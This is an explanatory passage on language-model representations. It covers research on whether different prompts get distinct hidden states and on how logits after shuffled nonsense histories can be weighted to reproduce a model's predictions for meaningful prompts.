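In GPT-style models, nonsense almost surely never lands exactly on a meaningful text, because different strings have different hidden states by the injectivity theorem. To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and other collections, including computer code. They compared the last-token hidden states of about five billion pairs of prompts and counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. The table gives the smallest distance they found in four of the models.

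| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

None of the pairs collided, but some came very close in the first layer. These raw distances are hard to compare between layers or models because hidden states differ in length.

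Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended each token in the vocabulary to each prompt. Most of the resulting strings end in a token that makes no sense there, so this comes closer to testing nonsense strings. They compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B and again found no collisions.

In another test, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed hidden state. It recovered every prompt exactly, including the random ones. But the algorithm needs the hidden states at all positions, so the result doesn't show how widely the hidden states of nonsense strings are spread at the last token.

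The theorem sets no minimum distance between the vectors of different inputs. A model has only finitely many possible inputs, so some smallest distance exists, but it can be far too small to matter in practice.

For a rough estimate of the gaps, suppose that all 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens are spread evenly over a cloud of radius 1 with 10 dimensions, the order of magnitude that Cheng and colleagues found for real text. By the formula (r/e)ᵈ, neighbouring strings would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. If the 10²⁶ text-like strings were scattered evenly through the same cloud, they would be about 0.0025 apart, and each would have some 10⁶⁸ nonsense strings closer to it than to any other text. Every string would still have its own vector, but rounding each coordinate to three decimal places would give vast numbers of nonsense strings the same one.

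Real clouds may look different at such small scales, because a sample of 50,000 passages can't show structure that fine. Tests on billions of pairs can't rule out the crowded arrangement either, since 20-token strings form about 10¹⁸⁷ pairs.

The theorem also makes one version of the separation claim true but uninformative. If every string has its own vector, a rule with intricate enough boundaries could sort all strings correctly by position, even in the crowded cloud, but it would amount to a list of every string. The separation claim is therefore useful only when it is limited to rules that are simple or that tolerate small changes in the vectors.

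### Generating a response from nonsense prompts

We can also compare strings by the predictions a model makes after reading them. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges these predictions in a table. Each row is a history (a string the model reads first), and each column pairs a future (a string added after the history) with a candidate next token. Each entry is the candidate's logit, defined here as its log probability minus the average log probability over all tokens.

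A table's rank is the number of rows needed to produce all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. The table for a trained language model has approximately low rank, meaning that a table of much lower rank comes close to it. To measure how close, Golowich and colleagues calculated its singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in the table. Apart from the largest, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to

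i^(−α)

For OLMo-7b and about 10,000 histories from Wikipedia, α was 0.536, compared with 0.374 for an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b. If the singular values followed these formulas exactly, the 500 strongest of 10,000 directions would account for about 76% of the table's total squared size in the trained model and 42% in the untrained one. Both figures leave out the largest singular value. The trained table is much more concentrated, but it isn't limited to a few directions.

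If α is above 0.5, the squared singular values have a finite sum however many there are, so a fixed number of directions can reach a given relative accuracy for a table of any size. With α at 0.536, that number may be huge. The bound on the error falls in proportion to r^(−0.036), where r is the number of directions, so halving it takes over 200 million times as many directions.

Golowich and colleagues then replaced the futures with nonsense by shuffling tokens among them. The relations between histories stayed largely the same. If one combination of histories nearly cancelled out another when real text followed, it usually did so when shuffled text followed too. After reading a passage and then some shuffled tokens, OLMo-1b still made predictions that depended on the passage in much the same way, rather than simply resetting to a default prediction.

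They went on to generate text without giving the model the target prompt during generation. They took 40,000 histories of 8 to 30 tokens from Wikipedia and shuffled all the tokens among them. For each of 50 ordinary target prompts, they looked for weights v_h, one for each nonsense history h, that made

row of target ≈ Σ_h v_h × (row of h)

They fitted the 40,000 weights to 500,000 entries, from 10,000 shuffled futures with 50 candidate tokens each. To generate a response, they ran OLMo-1b on each nonsense history, took the weighted sum of the resulting logits, converted it into probabilities and sampled a token. They then appended this token to every history and repeated these steps until they had 15 tokens.

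The responses were often awkward but usually reflected the target. After a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, one continuation called the station "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". On average, the predictions were closer to the model's true predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model restricted to its last five tokens.

The information about the target came from the weights, because fitting them required the model's predictions for the target prompt. The nonsense histories supplied the vectors that the weights combined. For example, the vector (3, 1) is twice (1, 1) plus (1, −1), although neither of those vectors is close to it.

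This works only if the rows for the nonsense histories differ from one another. If OLMo-1b had made identical predictions after every nonsense history, the rows would have been identical, every combination would have been a multiple of the same row, and the same nonsense could not have reproduced 50 different targets. The differences between rows may still be small, though, because large positive and negative weights can magnify them.

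The result also counts against a strong version of the separation claim, in which nonsense and meaningful text lead to predictions that vary in entirely different directions. But the two sets of predictions can vary in the same directions and still occupy separate regions. In the example, the vertical line x = 2 separates (3, 1) from the two vectors that produce it.

A flat boundary can separate a target from a set of nonsense rows unless the target is a weighted average of those rows, with no negative weights and a total weight of one. Golowich and colleagues allowed negative weights and any total. Nonsense rows could therefore combine to rebuild a meaningful response and still form a separate group, as shuffled passages seem to do in a middle layer of Llama 3.
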